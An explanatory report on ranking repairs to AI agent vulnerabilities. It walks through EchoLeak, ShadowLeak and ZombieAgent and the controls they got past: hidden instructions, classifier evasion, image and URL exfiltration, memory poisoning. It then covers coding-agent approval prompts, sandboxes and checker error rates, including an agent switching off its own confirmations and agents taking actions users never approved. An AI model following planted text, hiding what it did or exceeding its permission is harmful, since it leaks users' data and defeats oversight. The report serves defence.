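# Prioritising remediation of AI security vulnerabilities across defensive layers

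## Layered defences around AI systems and the problem of ranking repairs

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code shell. Agents often work with private data while reading text written by strangers, and no single defence reliably stops those strangers from using the text to take control of the agent. Developers therefore combine several kinds of defence, or layers: resistance trained into the model, limits on what the agent may do, isolation of the code it runs, limits on outgoing traffic, and monitoring. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) connects this arrangement to an old lesson of computer security, that hardening one component is valuable but rarely enough.

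Researchers and attackers find weaknesses in each of these layers, and security teams cannot repair them all at once. Remediation means removing a weakness or changing the system so that nobody can exploit the weakness. Deciding what to remediate first is difficult because the value of a repair in one layer depends on what the other layers do.

### One email through the layers

An online shop might use an AI support agent to read customer email, look up orders in a database and write replies. Someone could send it a question about a late parcel and add below, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up other customers' addresses and include them in the reply.

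This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it can work. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and developers can enforce the difference so that the engine never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from the tokens so far. The shop's instructions and the stranger's email sit in one sequence, with no enforced boundary between them.

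The first defences against the email are the model's training and any filter in front of it. Developers can make injection harder by training the model to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the data that resembles an instruction, and by marking the email as data. Filters look for suspicious text before the model processes it. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that such guardrails catch most injections but that blocking all of them is currently impossible.

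If the model follows the hidden instruction, its database query must then pass the permission controls, the rules or approval steps that decide which tools, data and actions an agent may use. If the agent's database account can read only the sender's own orders, the query for other people's addresses returns nothing. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Permissions cannot withhold something the job requires. This agent has to send replies, so an attacker who controls the model can send them too.

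Narrow permissions are also harder to write for some agents than for others. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs write access to one comment box and nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permission it needs changes, when the model's context already contains text from strangers. The shop's agent does only one job, so its limits are much easier to write in advance.

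If the agent runs code, such as a short script to add up refunds, that code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks it can reach. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), which grew out of an internal guide for engineers at Liberis, recommends containers for this purpose but warns that if a container holds a file of credentials and the agent inside it browses untrusted websites, the model can still leak the credentials. The sandbox does little against the planted email, because the agent reaches the customer table and the mailbox through tools that the shop connected on purpose.

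Egress control limits where a system may send data. A list of approved destinations would stop the agent from posting addresses to a server of the attacker's choosing. *Agentic AI and Security* lists less obvious routes that also need closing, including a request for an image whose web address contains the stolen data and a comment on a page that turns out to be public. The support agent's reply is even harder to block, because the attacker is the customer and the approved destination is therefore the attacker's own inbox.

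Monitoring means watching an agent's actions or outputs to detect and stop harm. For example, an alert might fire when one email about one parcel leads to forty lookups. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed calls can give early warning. To prevent a leak, a monitor must hold back the reply before it is sent, because a log only records what happened.

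The alert goes to a person, who can disconnect the agent, cancel its credentials and work out which customers to inform. This response can stop a second leak but cannot recall an email that has already gone out.

### Limits in code and judgements by a model

The database account, the container and the list of approved destinations are ordinary code, which gives the same answer to the same request every time. Trained resistance and model-based filters and monitors depend on a model's judgement, which sometimes fails. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a gatekeeper that correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, leaving an attacker to exploit the other 1%. If each attempt were independent, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better than random attempts because they can search for inputs that look harmless and still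 cause a violation.

This is why David C wants designers to prioritise safeguards that constrain the system's actions over keeping malicious text away from the model. Unit 42 similarly distinguishes "soft" from "hard" defences. An agent that prepares its owner for meetings needs a tool to read email but not one to write it, and no incoming message can make the agent use a tool it does not have.

Code also fails, but in a different way. It enforces what somebody wrote, including the mistakes, and an attacker who finds a mistake can exploit it every time. Its rules also have to apply at a point in the system where the relevant action can be identified. Browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about keystrokes does little to distinguish reading a page from deleting an account. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a research sandbox that instead applies its rules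 to the web requests the clicks produce, where the action can be identified. The shop has an easier version of the same problem, since a database can enforce "only this customer's orders" but not "only reasonable replies".

Stacking several model-based layers may also give less protection than expected, because a filter and a model with similar training could both misread the same sentence. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more layers fail for the same reason.

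### Severity, risk and repair

Vulnerability, likelihood and risk have fixed meanings here. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. Likelihood combines the estimated chance that somebody starts an attack within a stated period with the estimated chance that the attack then does harm. Risk depends on that likelihood and on the size of the harm.

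The term "severity" is ambiguous. NIST ties it to potential damage and says it depends on context. In vulnerability scoring, it has come to mean how bad a weakness is in itself, regardless of the system around it. A weakness can be severe in this narrower sense and still pose little risk, for instance on a machine that no attacker can reach and that holds nothing of value.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) expresses severity in the narrow sense as a number from 0 to 10, usually for a vulnerability with a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability in a product. For a Base score in version 3.1, the scorer judges whether an attack can come over a network, how complex it is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to take part, whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and how far confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer. A fixed formula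 turns these judgements into the score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and anything above that as critical. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) adapts the exploitability part of the formula to whole attack paths. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". It publishes only Base scores, so users have to account for changing threats and their own environment. If a vendor discloses no details, NVD assumes the worst and assigns 10.0. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also notes in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* that information about exposure and threat has to come from outside the score. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a test set in which security experts rescored real CVEs for particular products, because a flaw with a high general impact may do much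 less damage in a service that runs with low privileges.

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists four responses to a known risk: accept it, mitigate it, transfer part of it to another party such as an insurer, or avoid it by removing the exposed software or function. Mitigation includes both removing the vulnerability and adding defences around it. Only a patch, update or upgrade eliminates the vulnerability completely while keeping the function, but often none is available yet, or the organisation must wait for the next planned outage to install it.

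A compensating control then fills the gap. This is a defence elsewhere in the system that reduces the risk from a weakness that remains in place. NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls* is stricter, reserving the term for substitutes that give "equivalent or comparable protection" to the control they replace. For the shop, restricting the database account's permissions is a compensating control for a model that sometimes follows planted text. Souppaya and Scarfone add that somebody has to verify that the response works and keep checking that nobody has switched it off, a step busy teams can easily skip.

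### Why findings about AI systems are hard to rank

Ranking methods for ordinary software treat a flaw as either present or absent, but a language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Suppose an injection succeeds 5% of the time. A tester who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success, and may report that the system is safe. Testing after a repair has the same problem, because the unrepaired system would produce twenty clean runs 36% of the time. A finding about a model therefore needs a success rate and a number of attempts before anyone can compare it with another.

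Many findings also have no CVE. CVEs identify vulnerabilities in products, while the shop's problem may lie in how its own staff connected a model, a mailbox and a database account with overly broad access. According to NVD, a CVE record also requires an impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and some unwanted model behaviour has none. Without a CVE, a team cannot look the finding up in KEV, the US catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, or in EPSS, which estimates the probability of exploitation within 30 days. It also has to answer the questions in SSVC, a decision tree for choosing an action, from its own knowledge.

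Teams can score such findings themselves, but the scoring method affects the order of repairs. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same attacks on systems built around language models with CVSS 3.1 and with the risk rating method of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. One attack was rated medium under CVSS and low under OWASP. Even within the OWASP results, an attack with an overall score of 33.1 was rated medium, while another with a score of 32.1, which had a greater impact but a lower likelihood, was rated high. Which of these two a team addressed first would therefore depend on whether it sorted by score or by band.

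A weakness may also have no complete fix. The delays that Souppaya and Scarfone describe mostly concern patches that exist or will exist. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way developers learned to mitigate database injection, and he advises treating it as a risk that remains after every product and filter is in place. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. On those terms, a team can close a ticket to remove one tool, but never a ticket to "fix prompt injection".

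The harm a successful injection can do also depends on the tools. David C sets the impact at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to everything the model can call. The same weakness in the same model is a nuisance in a program that summarises public web pages for one reader, but a data breach in the shop's agent. *Agentic AI and Security* uses Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which makes a leak possible. Removing any one of them greatly lowers the risk. The support agent needs all three for its job, so the shop can only reduce each one.

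### A repaired filter and a stolen token

In this example, the shop's security team has two findings but time for only one repair this week. Testers have shown that reworded instructions get past the input filter and that the agent then sends out other customers' addresses by email. Separately, someone has copied the agent's access token from an old log file. The token is a string of characters that gives anyone who holds it access to the database. The team repairs the filter because the email demonstration is vivid.

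However good the repair is, the customer table is as exposed as before to a thief who holds the token. The thief can query the database directly, bypassing both the email filter and the model. These queries don't appear in the agent's activity log because the agent didn't make them.

Each finding belongs to an attack path, the sequence of steps from an attacker's entry point to a harm. In this example, two paths end at the same table. NIST considers it more useful to analyse how a set of vulnerabilities could work together than to analyse each one alone. It also describes threat shifting, in which attackers respond to a new safeguard by changing their timing, target, resources or method, including their attack path. Some attackers may therefore respond to the better filter by looking for a token, so the team would overstate the filter's benefit if it counted every blocked email as a prevented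 leak.

Cancelling the stolen token would close the thief's path today but leave the email path open. Replacing it with credentials that give access to one customer's orders for a few minutes would help on both paths, since a manipulated model and a thief would each get very little. A defence that lies on several attack paths is a shared control, and it can deserve a higher priority than a finding with a higher severity score. The narrower credentials may, however, take weeks of work on the database. The sensible order for this team is probably to cancel the token now, start on the narrower credentials, and let the filter wait, although the value of each step depends on how often all the layers on each path fail together.

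## EchoLeak and ShadowLeak: patched data leaks in AI assistants

In 2025, researchers showed that two widely used assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, would leak private data after reading a single planted email. Both vendors fixed the flaws, but the researchers who had found the ChatGPT flaw found a way around its fix less than two months later.

### Four controls in EchoLeak's path

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. Microsoft's Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving passages that look relevant from their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and passing them to a language model. Outsiders cannot use Copilot, but they can email the employee, and Copilot may retrieve their email alongside confidential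 documents. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on many ordinary office topics, so that one would probably match the employee's next question. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injections and block them before they reached the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if for a human colleague and never mentioned an AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, but that is probably not the whole problem, because requests to gather project information are normal in office emails.

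The model then followed the instructions, but Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the attacker had to extract the data another way. A link can send out stolen data contained in its address when the user clicks it. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but its filter recognised only one of several ways to write a link in Markdown, the formatting language of those answers, so a link in another notation got through. An image in the same notation required no click, because browsers fetch images automatically.

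The Copilot page has a content security policy, which lists the domains it may load images from. The policy blocked the attacker's own server but allowed Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any web address on request. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft's server, which passed the data on to the attacker. The researchers had already found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the user to accept an invitation.

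The last control was Copilot's citation of its sources, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. The attacker included an instruction in the email telling the model not to mention it.

Two of these controls, the classifier and the citations, depended on a model's judgement. The other two were ordinary code that worked as written, but the link filter's rule was incomplete and the image policy's list was too permissive. None of the four addressed what Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted sender leads the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He adds that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

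### Why the published scores differ

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while NVD gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability database entry, contains both assessments. Microsoft and NVD agree that the attack works over a network, is easy, needs no privileges or user action, and has a high impact on confidentiality. They disagree on two of the eight metrics used to calculate the score. Microsoft judged that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component (a changed "scope") and that the attack has a low impact on integrity, while NVD judged that scope does not change and that there is no impact on integrity. Adopting Microsoft's view of scope alone would raise NVD's score to 8.6, adopting its view of integrity alone would raise it to 8.2, and adopting both would raise it to 9.3.

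NIST, which runs NVD, explains its scoring choices in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025). Its analysts found it unclear whether scope changed, because they could identify no security boundary that the attack crossed, and they identified no effect on integrity. They gave the same reason about scope for eleven other Microsoft vulnerabilities in the table, so the disagreement may have more to do with how little Microsoft publishes than with Copilot. The change history on CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) supports this explanation. When NVD added its score on 10 July 2025, the record linked only to Microsoft's advisory, and the link to Aim Labs' account was added on 4 August. Based on that account, Microsoft's view of scope looks like the better one, since a flaw in Copilot exposed mail and files that other services are supposed to guard.

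A team that sorts by severity band would put EchoLeak in a different queue depending on which score it used. This made no practical difference to Microsoft's customers, because Microsoft runs the service and had deployed its fix before publishing the CVE. The other ranking signals also suit this kind of flaw poorly. In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded three SSVC inputs: no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. More than a year after the fix, GCVE still listed an EPSS estimate of 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of scored vulnerabilities. A customer who sorted by EPSS would rank EchoLeak near the top, even though only Microsoft could fix it and had already done so.

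### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has published little about the fix. In an advisory reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the company says that it has fully mitigated the vulnerability, that users don't need to do anything, and that it issued the CVE for transparency. It also reports no exploitation.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based entirely on public sources, dates the first remediation work to April 2025 and the full server-side fix to May. According to the study, Copilot now strips embedded images, as well as links in the overlooked notation, from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts.

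Removing the links and images breaks the chain that Aim Labs demonstrated. Public accounts do not establish whether Microsoft also closed the Teams relay or shortened the list of approved domains. The option to exclude external communications offers broader protection, but where it does not apply, Copilot still gives the same model both outsiders' text and private files. "Fully mitigated" therefore applies only to this vulnerability and is no reason to expect protection from the next one.

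STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a Copilot information-disclosure flaw from October 2025. It has the same ratings on all eight CVSS metrics as Microsoft gave EchoLeak, and therefore the same score of 9.3. Microsoft published another such flaw in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). These descriptions are too brief to establish that the later flaws share EchoLeak's cause. The identical scores illustrate that a team cannot use CVSS to tell a new flaw from an old one that has returned by another route.

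### ShadowLeak and the exit on OpenAI's side

The security company Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, a week after EchoLeak became public. The flaw was in Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. It affected users who had connected their Gmail accounts and let the agent browse the web. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a planted email led the agent to find an employee's name and address in another message, then open a page on the attacker's server with those details in the URL.

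The model was harder to get past than Copilot's classifier. It refused direct requests and several disguised ones, and it searched for information about suspicious addresses instead of opening them. But it did not refuse consistently, so the researchers told the agent to keep trying. They also invented a business reason for the request and had the model encode the personal details first, so that the layer making the web request received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports that the final version of the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran.

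EchoLeak sent data out through the employee's browser, whereas ShadowLeak sent it from OpenAI's servers. ShadowLeak's traffic therefore bypassed the employer's web gateway and the software on the employee's laptop, and the employer could neither block nor log it. OpenAI restricted the domains from which ChatGPT's interface could load images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open, so even a perfect copy of Microsoft's image policy would not have stopped the leak.

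OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware gives no CVE identifier or severity score for ShadowLeak, so a team comparing it with EchoLeak would have had to assign its own score.

### What the first repair missed

Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to open a web address only exactly as it had received it. CCStartup's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), a reposted news article, says ChatGPT could therefore no longer build an address out of words or names, add parameters to it, or insert the user's data. ShadowLeak depended on inserting data, so it stopped working.

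The agent could still choose which addresses to open. The researchers' new email listed complete addresses on the attacker's server, each standing for one character, and the agent spelled out the private data by opening them in sequence. This obeyed OpenAI's rule because the agent never altered an address. With addresses for 26 letters, ten digits and a space, each visit reveals about five bits. Even a choice between two addresses reveals one bit per visit, so limiting the number of addresses would slow this kind of leak without ending it.

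ChatGPT uses connectors to reach Gmail and other outside services, and memory to store information about the user between chats. OpenAI had also blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used connectors, and from opening an attacker's address that it found in memory. Radware discovered that ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. A file that the user shared once could plant a rule in memory to read a particular email before every answer. The attacker's addresses were in that email, not in memory, so neither restriction applied.

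The researchers reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, on 16 December. *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links that come from emails, except well-known public ones. This is a stronger fix because it limits where the agent can go, not just how it may write an address. A page that an attacker has just set up should not qualify for the exception. The reported restriction concerns links from emails, but Radware warns that any document, ticket or code repository that ChatGPT can read through a connector could also contain planted instructions.

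### Repairing an instance or a class

OpenAI's first repair removed one instance of the vulnerability by blocking the route that somebody had demonstrated. Removing the whole class would require eliminating a condition that every route of that kind needs. Microsoft and OpenAI had four kinds of repair available, which differ greatly in how much of the class they remove.

| Repair | What it stops | What can still get through | Cost to the user |
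|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the input | Familiar wordings and formats | New wordings and formats | Small, apart from false alarms |
| Keep untrusted text away from private data | Leaks through planted text, whatever the exit | Planted text already stored among trusted data | No answers that combine the two |
| Restrict outgoing requests | Leaks to unapproved destinations | Relays on approved domains, and exits nobody listed | Fewer links, images and web sources |
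| Narrow the assistant's access | Loss of data it can no longer read | Loss of data it still needs | Less complete answers |

Input filtering blocks individual attacks. Radware suggests stripping invisible text from emails before an agent reads them, which takes little effort and would catch some versions of ShadowLeak. It would have missed EchoLeak, whose instructions could pass for ordinary business writing.

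Keeping untrusted text away from private data can eliminate this class of leak if code enforces the separation. Reddy and Gujral propose a weak and a strong version. The weak version only marks external text as data, so protection still depends on how the model handles it. In the strong version, Copilot draws each answer from sources at a single trust level and includes external mail only when the user asks for it. They argue that EchoLeak then "fails by design", but their table of defences marks this measure as failing against the final leak. The table is theoretical, as they ran no experiments. The argument in their text is more convincing, because an answer based only on an outsider's email contains no internal document to steal.

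The same repair is harder to apply to ShadowLeak. The attacker's email and the confidential HR message were in the same Gmail inbox, so separating the mailbox from other sources would not have kept them apart. OpenAI would have had to separate messages by sender within the mailbox, but people use an email assistant largely because it can draw on messages from all senders together.

Restricting outgoing requests stops a whole class of leaks only if the restrictions cover every route out and no approved destination forwards data elsewhere. Closing the Teams relay would fix only that one route. Refusing to load any external image in a Copilot answer would stop all leaks through images, including those through undiscovered relays, although a user could still click a bad link. Only the vendor can restrict requests that start on its own servers.

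Narrower access reduces what an attacker gets, although it does not make the attack less likely to succeed. It is also one of the few measures customers can take themselves, for example by not connecting a mailbox to ChatGPT.

Radware favours continuous monitoring that compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for. This could catch leaks that take a new route, but the software has to infer intent and will sometimes get it wrong. Radware also promotes a product for this kind of monitoring.

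Both vendors were right to want a quick repair, since each faced a working attack, but closing the finding afterwards would be a mistake. An instance repair works only until somebody finds the next route, which took under two months for ShadowLeak. The researchers who found that route already knew the agent well, and other attackers might have needed longer. In a statement quoted in aggregoctt's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, Radware argues that attackers can easily write prompts that comply with rules of this sort and still do harm. A team ranking repairs should therefore count an instance repair as delaying the next attack, and keep the class repair on the list at close to its original priority.

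### Withholding one capability

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) attributed EchoLeak to the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, turns a similar idea into a design limit. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve the agent's actions.

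Copilot and Deep Research each had all three properties, and removing any one of them would have stopped the attacks described above. For Copilot, the natural first choice is to remove automatic requests to outside servers, since few questions about internal documents call for an image from the web. Removing either of the other two would make Copilot much less useful. It would be pointless without private data, and without email from outsiders it could not identify which of this week's client requests conflict with the project plan.

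Deep Research has no such easy option, because browsing is central to its purpose. In Radware's example, the user asked it to study the day's emails and check every source that might explain a process for new employees. Splitting this task into one session for mail and another for the web would preserve much of its value. But a user who pastes the mail summary into the web session would also be pasting in private data, and perhaps the planted instructions.

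The rule also depends on designers knowing which properties their system has. Copilot could not send email, its answers had external links removed, and its page could load images only from approved domains. A designer could reasonably have concluded that it had no external communication, but would have been wrong because of how the browser handled images.

Memory causes a different difficulty because the rule applies within a session, while memory persists across sessions. In ZombieAgent, a file put the instruction into memory in one chat, and the leak happened in later chats. A designer would have to treat memory as untrusted input once any outside document can influence its contents, so most assistants with memory would have the first property all the time.

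Some attacks do damage without sending any data out. Radware also altered a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, so that the user received harmful advice. The lethal trifecta does not cover this attack because it concerns only data theft. The Rule of Two covers it if the designer counts the stored history as private data. But an agent that reads strangers' messages and updates public records has only two of the properties, so it satisfies the rule even though a planted message could make it corrupt every record it can edit.

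When a task needs all three, the rule calls for supervision, which depends on what the supervisor can see. Reddy and Gujral suggest asking the user for consent before Copilot contacts an outside address. In EchoLeak, the browser's request went to a Microsoft Teams address, so an employee shown only the domain would have been deciding whether Microsoft 365 Copilot may contact Microsoft, and most people would have said yes. The prompt would have needed to show the data's final destination and to appear rarely enough that people still read it, which makers of coding tools have found hard to achieve.

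## Coding agents: approval prompts, sandboxes and automatic action checks

A coding agent edits a software project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer, often with access to passwords and production databases. It also reads bug reports, web pages and downloaded packages, any of which a stranger may have written. Claude Code is a useful case because its developer, Anthropic, has published error rates for several of its controls.

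### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask before changing a file or running any command other than a few harmless ones. A developer who knows the project can reject a command that makes no sense for the task, whether it came from a planted instruction or the model's own mistake.

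Developers approve nearly every action that coding agents ask to take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure measures how often developers approve something by mistake, because most commands are safe and even an attentive developer would approve most of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, although people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

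A study of 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts when there are too many. In each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers working on their own projects may do better.

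Many developers have switched the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow anything a general-purpose interpreter such as Python can run, which in effect allows everything. A security team that counts human approval as a layer should find out how many of its developers still use it.

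### Limits on files and network

The sandbox that Anthropic added in October 2025 replaces many of these separate decisions with one advance decision about what commands can reach. Sandboxed commands can read and write in the project's directory but cannot modify files elsewhere. They can connect to the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which allows approved domains and prompts the developer about new ones. The operating system enforces both limits on commands and any programs they start.

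A sandbox's network and file system limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without the file system limit, the agent could alter files outside the sandbox and use them to get around the network limit.

Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, and Anthropic did not report how many users or sessions it covers.

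The same post overstates the protection when it claims that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". A hijacked agent can still put harmful code into the project, which the developer may later run outside the sandbox. The agent can also send data to any approved domain that accepts it. According to Claude Almanac, a site that reproduces Claude documentation, the cloud version of Claude Code can reach GitHub and similar services by default, and attackers can open accounts there too. Anthropic reduces this danger by keeping the real GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. A separate service attaches them only after checking where the agent is sending code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted outbound routes nevertheless led Anthropic to revise its designs. EchoLeak also used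 a permitted route, through Microsoft Teams.

### A model that checks actions

Auto mode uses a model to approve actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. One component scans text the agent receives from files, web pages and tools, and adds a warning if it finds a likely injection. Another component, the checker, evaluates the agent's proposed actions before they run.

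File reads and searches run automatically without going through the checker. So do edits inside the project, because the developer can review them in version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project are checked in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block the action, the model reasons through the case and may allow it.

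The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that the agent has read. Planted text therefore cannot influence the checker directly, and a hijacked agent cannot use its explanations to justify an action to the checker. When the checker blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

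Anthropic tested the checker on real and synthetic actions, and on the same dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it independently on tasks designed to leave the scope of the user's permission unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives that study's detailed counts. A false positive is a harmless action that the checker blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action that goes ahead.

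| Test set | False positives | False negatives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% | not measured | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | not measured | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | not measured | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | not measured | 11% | Anthropic |
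| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the strengthening | not measured | 7% | Anthropic |
| 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19.8% | 81.0% | BestHub |

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions where an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

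In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. The ambiguous tasks focus on such cases, so their 81% does not contradict the 17%. Neither figure measures the error rate in everyday work.

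In BestHub's counts, 51 of the 115 excessive actions that went ahead never reached the checker, so a better checker could not have stopped them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* points to unmonitored file edits as a main cause. The checker missed 64 of the 91 excessive actions that did reach it.

In the tester study, people rarely caught the dangerous commands that the checker missed. They rejected only six of the 116 it allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

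### The agent that could switch off its own approvals

CVE-2025-53773 affected GitHub Copilot's coding agent. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, written by a researcher who found the flaw, demonstrates it in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The agent needed permission to run a command but not to edit project files, one of which could hold a setting that turned off all confirmations. Its edits took effect immediately, so text planted in source code or on a web page could make the agent turn off confirmations and then run commands on the developer's machine.

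Letting an agent edit project files freely is reasonable when they contain only the project's own code, which a developer can review and restore. Here, one of the files also controlled the approval prompts, so the prompts protected the developer only as long as the agent did not change that file.

Microsoft rated the flaw by its final effect, full control over what runs on the machine, and gave it a CVSS score of 7.8 (high), as MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) records. A tester who reported only the first effect, an unapproved change to one settings file, would have scored it 3.3 (low). That score uses Microsoft's ratings for how the attack works, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability.

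It ranks lower on other signals. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists an EPSS estimate of 2.6%, Microsoft's judgement that exploitation is "less likely", and a CVSS temporal score of 6.8 (medium). The temporal score adjusts the Base score for the state of exploit code and fixes. Microsoft rated the exploit code "unproven", but the CVE record links to Embrace The Red's working demonstration. Changing only that rating to "proof of concept" raises the temporal score to 7.0 (high).

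The record also lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although the researcher demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a different program. A team that checked its software inventory against the record could have missed VS Code.

Even a score of 7.8 is probably too low for a team that relies on approvals. Because a person has to approve each command, the team may have left other weaknesses unrepaired, such as a model that sometimes follows planted text. If the agent can turn approvals off, that justification no longer holds for any of them. CVSS rates the damage from one vulnerability and doesn't measure this combined effect, so the team has to account for it by listing the weaknesses that approvals were containing.

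Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025, about six weeks after the researcher reported it. He had also pointed out other files the agent could write to that could lead to code execution, including task definitions, lists of external tools and the settings of other coding agents in the same folder. Protecting one setting is an instance repair, while the class repair is to require approval before the agent changes any file that controls an agent or starts a program.

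Claude Code's checker has a rule against changes to the agent's own permissions. Such a rule can block only actions that are sent to the checker, so control files inside a project need separate protection wherever ordinary project edits skip the check.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

These controls matter less if the model rarely follows planted instructions. The best models of 2026 rarely do, although published rates vary greatly with the test and the number of attempts allowed.

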